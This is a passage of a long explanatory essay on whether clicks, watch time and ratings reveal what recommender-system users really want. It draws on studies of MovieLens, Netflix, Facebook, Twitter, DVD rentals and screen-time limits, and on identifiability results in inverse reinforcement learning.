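The second test uses MovieLens, a website that recommends films to people based on their ratings. The dataset holds 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users, but it lacks the click data the method needs, which would show the films each user saw listed and the one they chose. Anwar and colleagues simulated this data. They took 25 ratings from each sampled user, treated each as one round of consumption in timestamp order, and generated the list of films that a ratings-based recommender might have shown at that point. If the user had rated a film from outside the sample, the researchers counted it as an outside option.

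They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect MovieLens ratings, so the ratings measure enrichment directly. They estimated temptation and the choice weights on that basis, then simulated 50 rounds of viewing, treating the estimates as the true values. In the simulation, the proposed strategy beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

The MovieLens test is weak evidence about real viewing. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied about 24,800 MovieLens users who each gave at least 35 ratings between 2015 and 2018. Some 49 percent entered all their ratings in a single day. Nobody watches 35 films in a day, so the timestamps record when people rated films, often long after seeing them. The order also depends on the website, which asks new users to rate 15 films from a pool of mostly famous ones before they can use the full system.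 What the method measures as a film's temptation may therefore be little more than how early MovieLens listed it. The test shows that the method can run on real ratings and produce a coherent model, but the data don't include anyone choosing a tempting film over a better one.

### Crowding out without temptation

Recommenders can also leave out better items when users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who repeatedly choose the best option for themselves from a set of recommendations and an outside option. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which users are which type, but it can learn from their choices.

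Ranking by predicted clicks can lower users' average gain. Suppose 80 percent of users gain 3 from a popular film and nothing from a niche one, while the other 20 percent gain 2 from a popular film and 10 from a niche one. Everyone has an outside option worth 1. All users will accept a popular film, but only a fifth will accept a niche one, so a recommender that ranks by predicted clicks fills a two-film page with popular films. Every user clicks, and the average gain is 2.8. A page with one film of each kind gets the same engagement and an average gain of 4.4. Each user's first choice from the mixed page also shows whether they belong to the minority, which the all-popular page can't show because everyone clicks on a popular film.

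Besbes and colleagues recommend starting with a mix for this reason, and find that this comes close to the best achievable utility and engagement at once as a platform plans further ahead. Their advice conflicts with the lesson of videos B and C. Adding a different kind of item to the page helps users and teaches the platform about them if clicks reflect value, but if clicks reflect temptation, the added item may be the one that harms them. Anwar and his co-authors acknowledge that a platform learns more by showing a wider range of items, but that a wider range is more likely to include something very tempting.

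Netflix offers large-scale evidence on popular titles crowding out better matches. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days in early 2025 with subscribers who received every improvement made in that time, about 8.5 million people in total. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5 percent of titles, mainly towards titles of middling popularity. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles played rose by 1.2 percent, so better matching and higher engagement went together in this case.

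The experiment doesn't show whether the added viewing was worthwhile, because that depends on what users would have done with the time instead, which Netflix's data don't record. Users gave 0.57 percent more positive "thumbs" ratings in total, but they gave them to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra titles were marginal ones that people would otherwise have skipped.

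## Can clicks and watch time reveal what users want?

Netflix may not be able to learn whether the extra viewing was worthwhile by collecting more records of the same kind. Economists call a quantity identified if someone with unlimited data of a given kind could work out its value. A large platform can run an experiment for longer to estimate an identified quantity more precisely, but this won't help if the quantity isn't identified.

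### What session lengths leave open

In the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, raising the span q or the moreishness p can lengthen the average session by the same amount. In this model, even the full distribution of session lengths does not let a platform tell which of the two changed.

Let A be the number of wanted items, and let B be the number of items, counting from the last wanted one, until the impulsive system lets go. Both are geometric waiting times, like the number of coin tosses up to the first head. The chance of stopping after each item is 1 − q for A and 1 − p for B. Both counts include the last wanted item, so the length of the session is

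T = A + B − 1

The order in which we add two numbers makes no difference to their sum, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution of T unchanged. The formula confirms it. When p and q differ, a session has exactly t items with probability

P(T = t) = (1 − p)(1 − q)(qᵗ − pᵗ)/(q − p)

and swapping the letters flips the sign of the top and the bottom of the fraction, which cancels out.

The two earlier feeds, a long-span feed (q = 0.75, p = 0.5) and a moreish feed (q = 0.5, p = 0.75), both average five items. In both, 12.5 percent of sessions stop after one item and 15.6 percent after two. But with v = 3 and W = 1, the user's utility is 7 in the long-span feed, where the user wants four of the five items, and 1 in the moreish feed, where the user wants only two.

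From the average session length and the share of one-item sessions, a platform that believed the model could work out that its two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.75, but not which is the span and which is the moreishness. The value v doesn't appear in the formula. The only evidence about v is that the user visits, which means that utility isn't negative, so v must be at least 1.25 if the feed is the long-span one and at least 2.5 if it is the moreish one. The same records therefore fit any utility from zero upwards.

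### Asking after the session

Suppose the platform also asks users, when they leave, how worthwhile the session was, and their answers are a noisy measure of the reflective system's utility. Theorem 5.1 in the same paper describes how these answers should vary with session length. The average utility of a session of a given length, for the two feeds above, is as follows.

| Items in the session | Long-span feed | Moreish feed |
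|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

A ten-item session contains about 8.2 wanted items in the long-span feed and about 2.8 in the moreish one. The theorem has three cases.

- If q is greater than p, satisfaction rises with length once sessions are long enough. It rises from the start if v is more than 2W.
- If q is less than p, satisfaction falls with length once sessions are long enough. It falls from the start if v is less than 2W.
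- If q and p are equal, an extra item adds half a wanted item on average. It brings v/2 and costs W, so satisfaction rises only if v is more than 2W.

Session lengths already give the two probabilities, so the platform can tell which is which by learning whether long sessions leave people more or less satisfied. It needs to look at long sessions because satisfaction can fall before it rises. If v were only 1.5 in the long-span feed, satisfaction would fall from 0.5 after one item to 0.4 after two, and start to rise only later.

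The theorem describes one user, or many identical ones. Real users differ, and people who get more out of a feed may also stay longer. Reported satisfaction could then rise with session length across all users, even if each person's long sessions were their worst. The platform would have to compare sessions by the same person, and assume that people who regret a session answer the survey as often as people who don't.

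A second survey question measures moreishness more directly. The overrun averages p/(1 − p) items, so the platform can estimate p by asking users how much time they wanted to spend and subtracting their answer from the time they did spend. Researchers call this difference regretful use. An average gap of one item means p = 0.5, and a gap of three means p = 0.75.

Minimizing the gap would be a mistake. The gap is zero for a user who never visits, and in the earlier example where v = 3 + p, the best feed for the user still leads to an overrun of about 0.4 items a session. The gap also doesn't measure the harm done by the confusing tutorials, because their viewer wants every video until the problem is solved.

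### Working backwards from behaviour

With the dual-self model, a platform at least knows what kind of lapse to look for. Without any such model, it is much harder to infer what users want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, even an observer who could predict everything a person does could not rule out any reward function.

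Someone who watches gossip clips every night may love gossip and choose perfectly, may want nothing in particular and let the app run, or may hate gossip and always choose what they like least. The last explanation is absurd, although viewing data can't rule it out. Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails here. All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation of the behavior can be, while a realistic account of a person with ordinary wants and a few biases is more complicated. A preference for simplicity will therefore tend to favor the crudest form of revealed preference, in which people want exactly what they do, whether or not it is true.

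The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and nobody seriously believes in the gossip-hater. But that disbelief comes from what people already assume about human beings, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

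Knowing the kind of bias isn't always enough to infer what someone wants, either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which joining a gym has a reward of −1, working out a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. The person divides any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Beforehand, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Someone who foresees this never joins, and neither does someone who gets no benefit from exercise. Their records are identical, but the first person would gain 13 in undiscounted reward if they could commit to working out. Similarly, a subscriber who never opens a documentary might get nothing from it, or might benefit from it but foresee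 not following through. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that this difficulty affects most algorithms trained on human behaviour. They call a task an inversion problem if its goal is to infer from behaviour a mental state that the data don't record, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They compare this to commanding a submarine with no windows, using only the time that sound takes to echo back. To turn those times into distances, the commander needs to know how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more echoes doesn't replace this knowledge of physics.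 Similarly, they argue, more clicks improve predictions of clicks, but inferring preferences from clicks requires psychology.

Their version of the chip bowl is a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags at home as a commitment device. As the bags empty, the pantry orders larger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but it undoes the owner's attempt to eat less.

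Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan audited Facebook. The News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by friends of another religion lower for Indian users, even after the researchers accounted for how interested users said they were in the posts. Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm, which learns from slower and more deliberate choices, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the study, putting people under time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The researchers could find the gap between the ranking and what users wanted only by asking users directly.

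X combines predictions of fifteen user actions into one objective, but combining behaviours isn't the same as inversion, which means inferring what users want from what they do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that balancing several goals can't help if the goal that matters was never measured.

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) takes an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's main measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a subscriber who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it. The paper also gives two possible reasons why users say one thing and do another, which can't be told apart from the mismatch alone. Users may not know what they like, in which case the recommender should ignore what they say. Or they may be unhappy with what they do, in which case learning from their behaviour reinforces the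 habit they want to break.

Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted to keep behavioural data, which they accepted usually predicts responses better than ratings do, and to ask users for their stated goals as well. Ten years later, Uğurel and Yabe write that the dominant way of evaluating recommenders still treats behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies in which questionnaire answers matched users' true preferences better than behaviour did. This is encouraging, but logs don't contain users' true preferences, so these comparisons have to use something else the user said or did as the standard.

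### What richer behavioural data would need

Session length is a very coarse measure, but platforms also record who skips, who comes back, what people do at midnight and what they do when the interface changes. Some of these signals can separate the long-span feed from the moreish one, but each depends on an assumption about users that the signal itself can't confirm.

**How many people visit.** Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. Suppose users differ only in their outside option, W, which is spread evenly between 0 and 3. Everyone with W below 2.4, or 80 percent of users, will open the long-span feed, but only those with W below 1.2, or 40 percent, will open the moreish one. We can also calculate utility from the cut-off. A user exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by visiting, so the value of a session must equal the value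 of spending five items' worth of time elsewhere. That is 5 × 2.4 = 12 for the long-span feed and 5 × 1.2 = 6 for the moreish one. For a user with W = 1, subtracting 5 gives the same utilities as before, 7 and 1.

Inferring this from visitor counts requires the platform to know how outside options are distributed and users to foresee their overruns. If users were entirely naive, everyone with W below 3 would open either feed, so both feeds would get the same number of visitors. Return visits depend on users' foresight in the same way.

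*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines tolerance as continuing with something after realizing that it isn't interesting. Logs don't record that realization, so the paper counts a video view as tolerance if the user watches a smaller share of the video than they usually do. In a survey that mostly reached users of a Chinese website for software developers, 88 percent agreed that watching much less of something than usual suggests a lack of interest. Zou and colleagues then changed how a Chinese video platform's ranking model learned from these views, treating them as rejections in some tests and as weak signs of interest in others. In four week-long tests with 80,000 users each, the share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.15 to 0.67 percent on average, and watch time fell in three of the four. Results for single days ranged from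 −1.82 to +2.70 percent, so the averages are not very reliable.

The tests didn't measure satisfaction or regret, so their results show a gain for users only if short views are disappointing and long ones are welcome. But a viewer may leave a clear tutorial early because it solved their problem in the first minute, or watch a clip to the end because it hooked their impulsive system. Each view is also compared with the user's own average, so even someone delighted with everything will have some views that count as tolerance.

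Clicking is fairly automatic, while finishing an article or writing a comment takes more thought. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of action, because people probably consume content on impulse if it gets many clicks but few considered responses. Giving more weight to the slower actions should reduce the error in inferring what users want, but even comments can be partly impulsive. To estimate what a fully reflective user would do, the platform has to extend the trend from quick to slow actions beyond any behaviour it has observed, and it needs a model to predict whether the trend flattens or steepens there. Kleinberg and colleagues think psychology mostly lacks models precise enough for this, since its findings tend to give the direction of an effect but not its size.

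A small survey could supply some of the information that clicks and watch time miss. If it finds that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, an algorithm can apply that to similar people who never answered, provided that the link between their characteristics and their preferences stays stable. A partial correction can still help. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top of the page, even though the designers still couldn't tell everything else about what searchers wanted.

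Time of day helps a platform identify impulsive scrolling only if p changes at night while q and v stay the same. People who scroll for a long time at midnight may be tired and have less self-control, but they may also finally have an hour to enjoy it.

**Breaks and autoplay.** A platform can also run experiments. In both feeds, one item in five is the last of its session. Suppose the platform inserts a break after a randomly chosen item, and the break always returns control to the reflective system. Users who still want more will continue, and those who have had enough will leave. Users will leave at 40 percent of breaks in the long-span feed and 80 percent in the moreish one, a large and easily measured difference. Autoplay provides the reverse test. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

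These tests are the most convincing of the behavioural methods because the platform causes the change itself. But Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how a break or an autoplay button affects users, which can't come from the data alone. If a break mostly irritates people, some users who wanted to stay will leave, and the platform will mistake a good feed for a moreish one.

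## Do engagement signals track impulsive choice?

To test whether clicks and viewing reflect impulse, some researchers have compared what people choose on the spot with what they choose in advance or with more time. Others have compared engagement with what users say they think of the items a platform shows them. The differences mostly point towards impulse, but several are small.

### Tonight's film and next week's

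Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, had people choose films to watch from a list of 24 that included highbrow films such as *Schindler's List* and lowbrow ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, reports that 66 percent picked a lowbrow film for the same evening, 37 percent for the following Wednesday and 29 percent for the Wednesday after that.

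The beta-delta formula can reproduce this reversal. Laibson supposes that *Four Weddings* gives 7 units of pleasure at once, while *Schindler's List* gives 4 at once and another 4 later. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a viewer choosing for tonight values *Four Weddings* at 7 and *Schindler's List* at 6. When the same viewer chooses for next week, β halves all the pleasure from both films, so *Four Weddings* is worth 3.5 and *Schindler's List* is worth 4.

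Part of the shift may come from a taste for variety, since Read and colleagues also found that people who choose several films together pick a greater mix than people who choose one at a time. That could explain why someone adds *Schindler's List* to their choices, but not why they leave it until last. The division of films into highbrow and lowbrow is a more serious weakness. Farrell (2004), in *More on Netflix*, published an email from Hunt Stilwell, a former Netflix subscriber who had ordered worthy films because he wouldn't be watching them right away. Stilwell recognized his own behavior in the experiment but doubted that highbrow films are much more of a burden to the viewer than lowbrow ones. The beta-delta explanation works only if highbrow films give less now and more later, and Laibson assumes the later 4 units in his example.

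### Rented first, returned last

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same reversal in the records of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail rental company. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted and had three at home at a time for a flat monthly fee, with no late fees. The queue shows which films they planned to watch, and the order of returns roughly indicates which they watched first.

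The researchers placed each film on a scale from "want" (mostly short-term value) to "should" (mostly long-term value). They had 145 American volunteers rate films, matched 500 of those films to Quickflix's catalogue, and used genre, age and other features to predict scores for all 17,258 titles. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, had the strongest "should" score.

Customers kept "should" films only slightly longer. Each standard deviation towards "should" added 2 percent to the holding time, or about a quarter of a day on an average of 12 days. Even at the extremes, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* only a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

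The researchers examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 percent of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3 percent of the time when it was more of a "want". The gap was 1.3 percentage points after controlling for film length and differences between customers, so most of the reversals would have happened anyway.

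The true effect is probably larger. In some pairs the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so no reversal was possible. The "should" scores are also imprecise, since film features explained only 44 percent of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. When Milkman and colleagues estimated the effects customer by customer, they were two and a half to seven times as large. But those customers rented more than the rest, and only 55 percent of them showed the effect, when about 50 percent would by chance.

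Anwar and colleagues cite the DVD study as evidence that people's stated preferences differ from what they consume, and they expect their enrichment-temptation model to suit film and video services better than social feeds. The DVD study used queues rather than ratings, so the comparison is inexact. But their method needs ratings and choices to differ clearly, and a gap as small as the one at Quickflix would give it little information.

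### What an algorithm learns from rushed choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested impulse by varying how much time people had to choose. They showed 981 Americans a series of film recommendations from strangers and asked each person to choose four films. They randomly assigned the strangers names that suggest a race and a gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

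Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

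A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points with plenty of time and 0.5 points when rushed, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones.

Agan and colleagues attribute this to how ranking works. An algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise, and then turns any remaining difference into an order. Suppose two films are identical except for the recommender's name, and the algorithm predicts that people will choose them 18.3 and 17.8 percent of the time. It will rank the first above the second every time. This amplification is a real danger, but it also weakens the second experiment. An algorithm ranks just as consistently when the pattern in its training data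 is due to chance, so the tilt in its rankings doesn't prove that the rushed men were biased.

The Facebook audit lacked this control but studied a real platform. In a survey of 300 people, users said they decided whom to add as a friend more deliberately than they reacted to posts. Interviewers then went through the first 60 posts in the News Feeds of 662 American users, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post by a person. Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. For the rankings of suggested friends, collected from 436 users, the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places.

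The results from 200 users in India, where the researchers defined groups by religion, were similar but less precise. The gap was 1.11 places in the News Feed and about 0.2 places in friend suggestions, though the latter gap could be as large as 0.84.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers recorded the ten posts each person had most recently reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 59.9 percent of those posts, compared with 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7 percent of the ten posts that users rated highest. Users' reactions were therefore further from their stated wishes than Facebook's ranking was. Part of that gap comes from the ranking, because people can only react to what they see.

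Agan and colleagues accept that the two Facebook algorithms differ in much more than the speed of the choices they learn from. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. An algorithm could match familiarity perfectly and still miss the people a user would like to meet. And because the audit tests only for bias towards one's own group, it can't show that quick reactions mislead a recommender about gossip or cat videos.

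### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked more broadly whether people valued what an engagement-based ranking selected for them. For each of 806 American Twitter users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the user's personalized feed, while hiding them from the user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The recent tweets already reflect users' decisions about whom to follow, so any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

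The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations (how much ratings usually vary from tweet to tweet). Positive numbers mean the personalized feed scored higher.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that the personalized feed kept people on the site longer than the chronological one. In the audit, users valued tweets from the personalized feed only slightly more than those from the chronological feed, and they valued its political tweets less. The engagement signals therefore gave some indication of what users valued, but they were a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see.

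Milli and colleagues also built each user a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. At Facebook, by contrast, people's stated wishes favoured their own group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas the racial and religious biases at Facebook may be reflexes. If they are right, a platform that served people's considered wishes would not necessarily make them more tolerant.

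The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and leaned more towards the Democrats. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that it has shown them. The audit covers one fortnight before Twitter became X, when the ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, not the fifteen actions in X's 2026 code. Bouchaud and colleagues audited Twitter at about the same time and also found that it favoured emotional posts, but two audits from 2023 don't show how the current feed would score.

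### Which choice was the mistake?

All four studies show people choosing differently in different conditions, but the slower choice is not necessarily the right one. Someone who comes home exhausted and picks an action film over a subtitled documentary may need a rest.

A need for rest can't explain the reversals by itself. People who knew they would be tired next Wednesday would pick a light film for that evening in advance too. Those who plan to watch a documentary and then switch to a light film must either be present-biased or have misjudged how tired they would be, and in the second case the plan was the mistake. Read and colleagues end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, but they can't tell from their experiment.

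In the DVD study, Milkman and colleagues surveyed 121 people who had returned a "should" film after a "want" film they had rented later. About 65 percent said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, and 31 percent said they were saving the "should" film until they were in the mood. The second group may have had a good reason to wait, but if waiting were the best policy, experience shouldn't change it. In fact, the extra holding time per step towards "should" fell from about 2.1 to 1.3 percent for a customer with one standard deviation more past rentals. Customers also didn't cut back on "should" films as they gained experience. This counts against the idea that they ordered documentaries just to flatter themselves, because they would presumably have learned to stop.

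The customers clearly learned something, but not necessarily self-control. Experienced renters might just be better at predicting which evenings suit a documentary. The learning effect was also too weak to detect in the order in which customers returned their rentals.

Aspiration is a bigger worry when researchers ask people what they want, because people may give the respectable answer. Agan and colleagues asked 50 of their Facebook participants what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race. In the Twitter audit, users were willing to say they wanted tweets attacking the other side, even though disapproving of angry politics is the respectable answer, which suggests that they weren't just being polite.

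Regret is an even less reliable standard. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *When Virtue Is a Vice*, found that regret about indulging oneself fades with time, while regret about passing up an indulgence can grow. Someone who regrets an evening of videos the next morning may wish years later that they had relaxed more often. None of the four studies depends on regret, so hindsight can't explain their results. But this shift in regret is a problem for anyone who measures welfare by the reflective self's judgement, because that judgement may depend on when one asks.

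The laboratory experiment by Agan and colleagues is the hardest to explain away, because the researchers randomly assigned both the time pressure and the names, and a stranger's name can't make a film more restful or improving. But it is also the study that least resembles everyday use of a feed.

An experiment on late-night viewing can't separate impulse from real preference. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed by promoting, between 1 and 5 a.m., videos of celebrities telling them to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content and that the campaign revealed a hidden demand for it. They may be right,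 but people would also have watched more if the celebrity videos were merely hard to resist late at night.

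## How much media use comes from self-control problems?

An experiment can better separate impulse from real preference by letting people decide in advance how much they will use an app later. Allcott and colleagues ran one in 2020 with the roughly 2,000 American adults mentioned earlier, who slightly underestimated their future screen time. The researchers estimate that self-control problems caused 31 percent of the time participants spent on social media. About half of that figure comes from a measured effect and the rest from a model of habit.

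### The payment and the limits

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed software on their Android phones that recorded their use of web browsers and five social media apps, including Facebook and YouTube. Before the treatments began, they averaged 333 minutes of screen time a day, of which 153 were spent on browsers and these five apps.

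The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. A quarter of participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. They learned about the payment three weeks before that period began. Sixty percent of participants received a feature for setting daily time limits on any app. They weren't paid to use it, and changes to the limits didn't take effect until the next day. Most had to wait up to 20 minutes to extend a limit they had reached, or couldn't extend it at all.

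The payment changed daily use of the six apps as follows, compared with people who weren't paid.

| Period | Change in daily use | What the change helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payment | −5 minutes | Whether people plan around their habits |
| Three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (39 percent) | How strongly use responds to a price |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes | How strong the habit is |
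| Next three weeks | −12 minutes | How fast the habit fades |

Use stayed lower after the money stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming: using it less now makes people want it less later.

The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The reduction was still 19 minutes in the last week, so novelty can't explain much of it. In the final three weeks, 78 percent of the group still had limits tight enough to have restricted their original use. People who expected to follow their own plans would have little reason to set such limits.

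Both treatments lowered scores on a 16-question addiction scale. Participants reported less mindless use, less sleep lost to their phones and fewer sessions that ran longer than intended. The payment raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate. The limits raised it by 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

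### Habit, inattention and temptation

Habit formation isn't a mistake in itself. People may use an app more because they have learned whom to follow, and a fully rational person would take that into account.

Ignoring how current use affects later use is a mistake, and the three weeks before the payment provide a test for it. Someone who knows they will soon be paid to use Facebook less, and that cutting down now will make it easier to use less later, should start early. The model implies that participants would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day during those weeks if they had fully taken their habits into account. In the second half of the period, when the effect should have been strongest, they cut it by about 2 minutes a day. Yet they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but acted almost as if it didn't exist.

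The model represents present bias as temptation, written γ (gamma), which is the extra value an hour of use seems to have at the moment of choosing but not in advance. This makes predictions similar to those of the beta-delta formula and is easier to estimate for a single good. In its forecasts, the control group underestimated its use by 6 minutes a day. That is small beside its total use, but it is about a quarter of the 24 minutes a day that the limits removed in the first three weeks. Participants therefore underestimated their temptation by about 25 percent, even though the researchers paid them for accurate forecasts.

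### From 24 minutes to 31 percent

In the simplest version of the model, people choose their hours of daily use, x, by the rule

x = (a + γ + ζs − P) / h

where a is the appeal of the apps to that person, P is the price per hour, and h is how much the price must rise to cut use by one hour a day. The habit stock s sums up past use, and ζ (zeta) is how much it adds to the appeal of using the apps now. After each three-week period, the new habit stock is ρ × (s + x), so a share ρ (rho) of past use carries over.

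The experiment supplies the numbers.

1. **Price.** A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so h is about 2.68.
2. **Temptation.** The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or $1.09 an hour.
3. **Habit.** The effects that remained after the payment give a ρ of about 0.3. An extra minute a day in one period then directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total.
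4. **Feedback.** Those 0.49 minutes also feed the habit, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or about 1.96 minutes for each original minute.

Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 to account for habit gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of 153 minutes. Without the habit effect, the share would be 16 percent. The calculation removes only temptation and leaves people as inattentive to their habits as before, so the 31 percent doesn't include habits that would exist without temptation.

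People also vary widely around the average. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### What the 31 percent depends on

The weakest step is the habit multiplier. If the model and the estimates above were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits faded, from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead it shrank to 19 minutes by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have worn off, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either could be true, but the experiment directly supports only the 16 percent, and the rest is a projection.

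The projection is also imprecise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.11 to 0.49. With the other effects held fixed, those two values would attribute about 26 and 49 percent of use to self-control problems. The model also assumes that people respond equally to each extra dollar, which matters because it applies habits measured from a 56-minute cut to a 24-minute one.

Other evidence on habits is mixed. The field experiment in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to stop using it for four weeks. Their use afterwards was not significantly different from the control group's, and they reported worse mental health. Another group switched off personalized recommendations for four weeks and used Douyin significantly less afterwards. The short-video habit may therefore depend partly on how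 well the recommendations are personalized, though a month with a worse feed may just have made people like the app less.

The estimate is probably too low because it relies on the assumption that the limits removed all temptation. If people had never extended the limits they set, their use across all apps would have fallen by 53 minutes a day. Some extensions were surely lapses, although others may have been sensible exceptions. Alternative methods put γ between about $1 and $3 an hour, so $1.09 is near the bottom of the range.

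Other features of the experiment could make the estimate too high. The surveys guided people in choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and some may have set limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

### Where the saved time goes

People shifted about 12 of the 22 minutes that the limits saved to other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits. They also reported spending about 4 minutes more a day on the six apps on other devices, so their total screen time fell by much less than 22 minutes. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues don't have an explanation for the difference. If people moved to apps that tempted them just as much, the experiment understates their self-control problems with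 phones as a whole, but if they moved to apps they preferred on reflection, the limits worked as intended.

A much larger experiment found even more substitution. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps.

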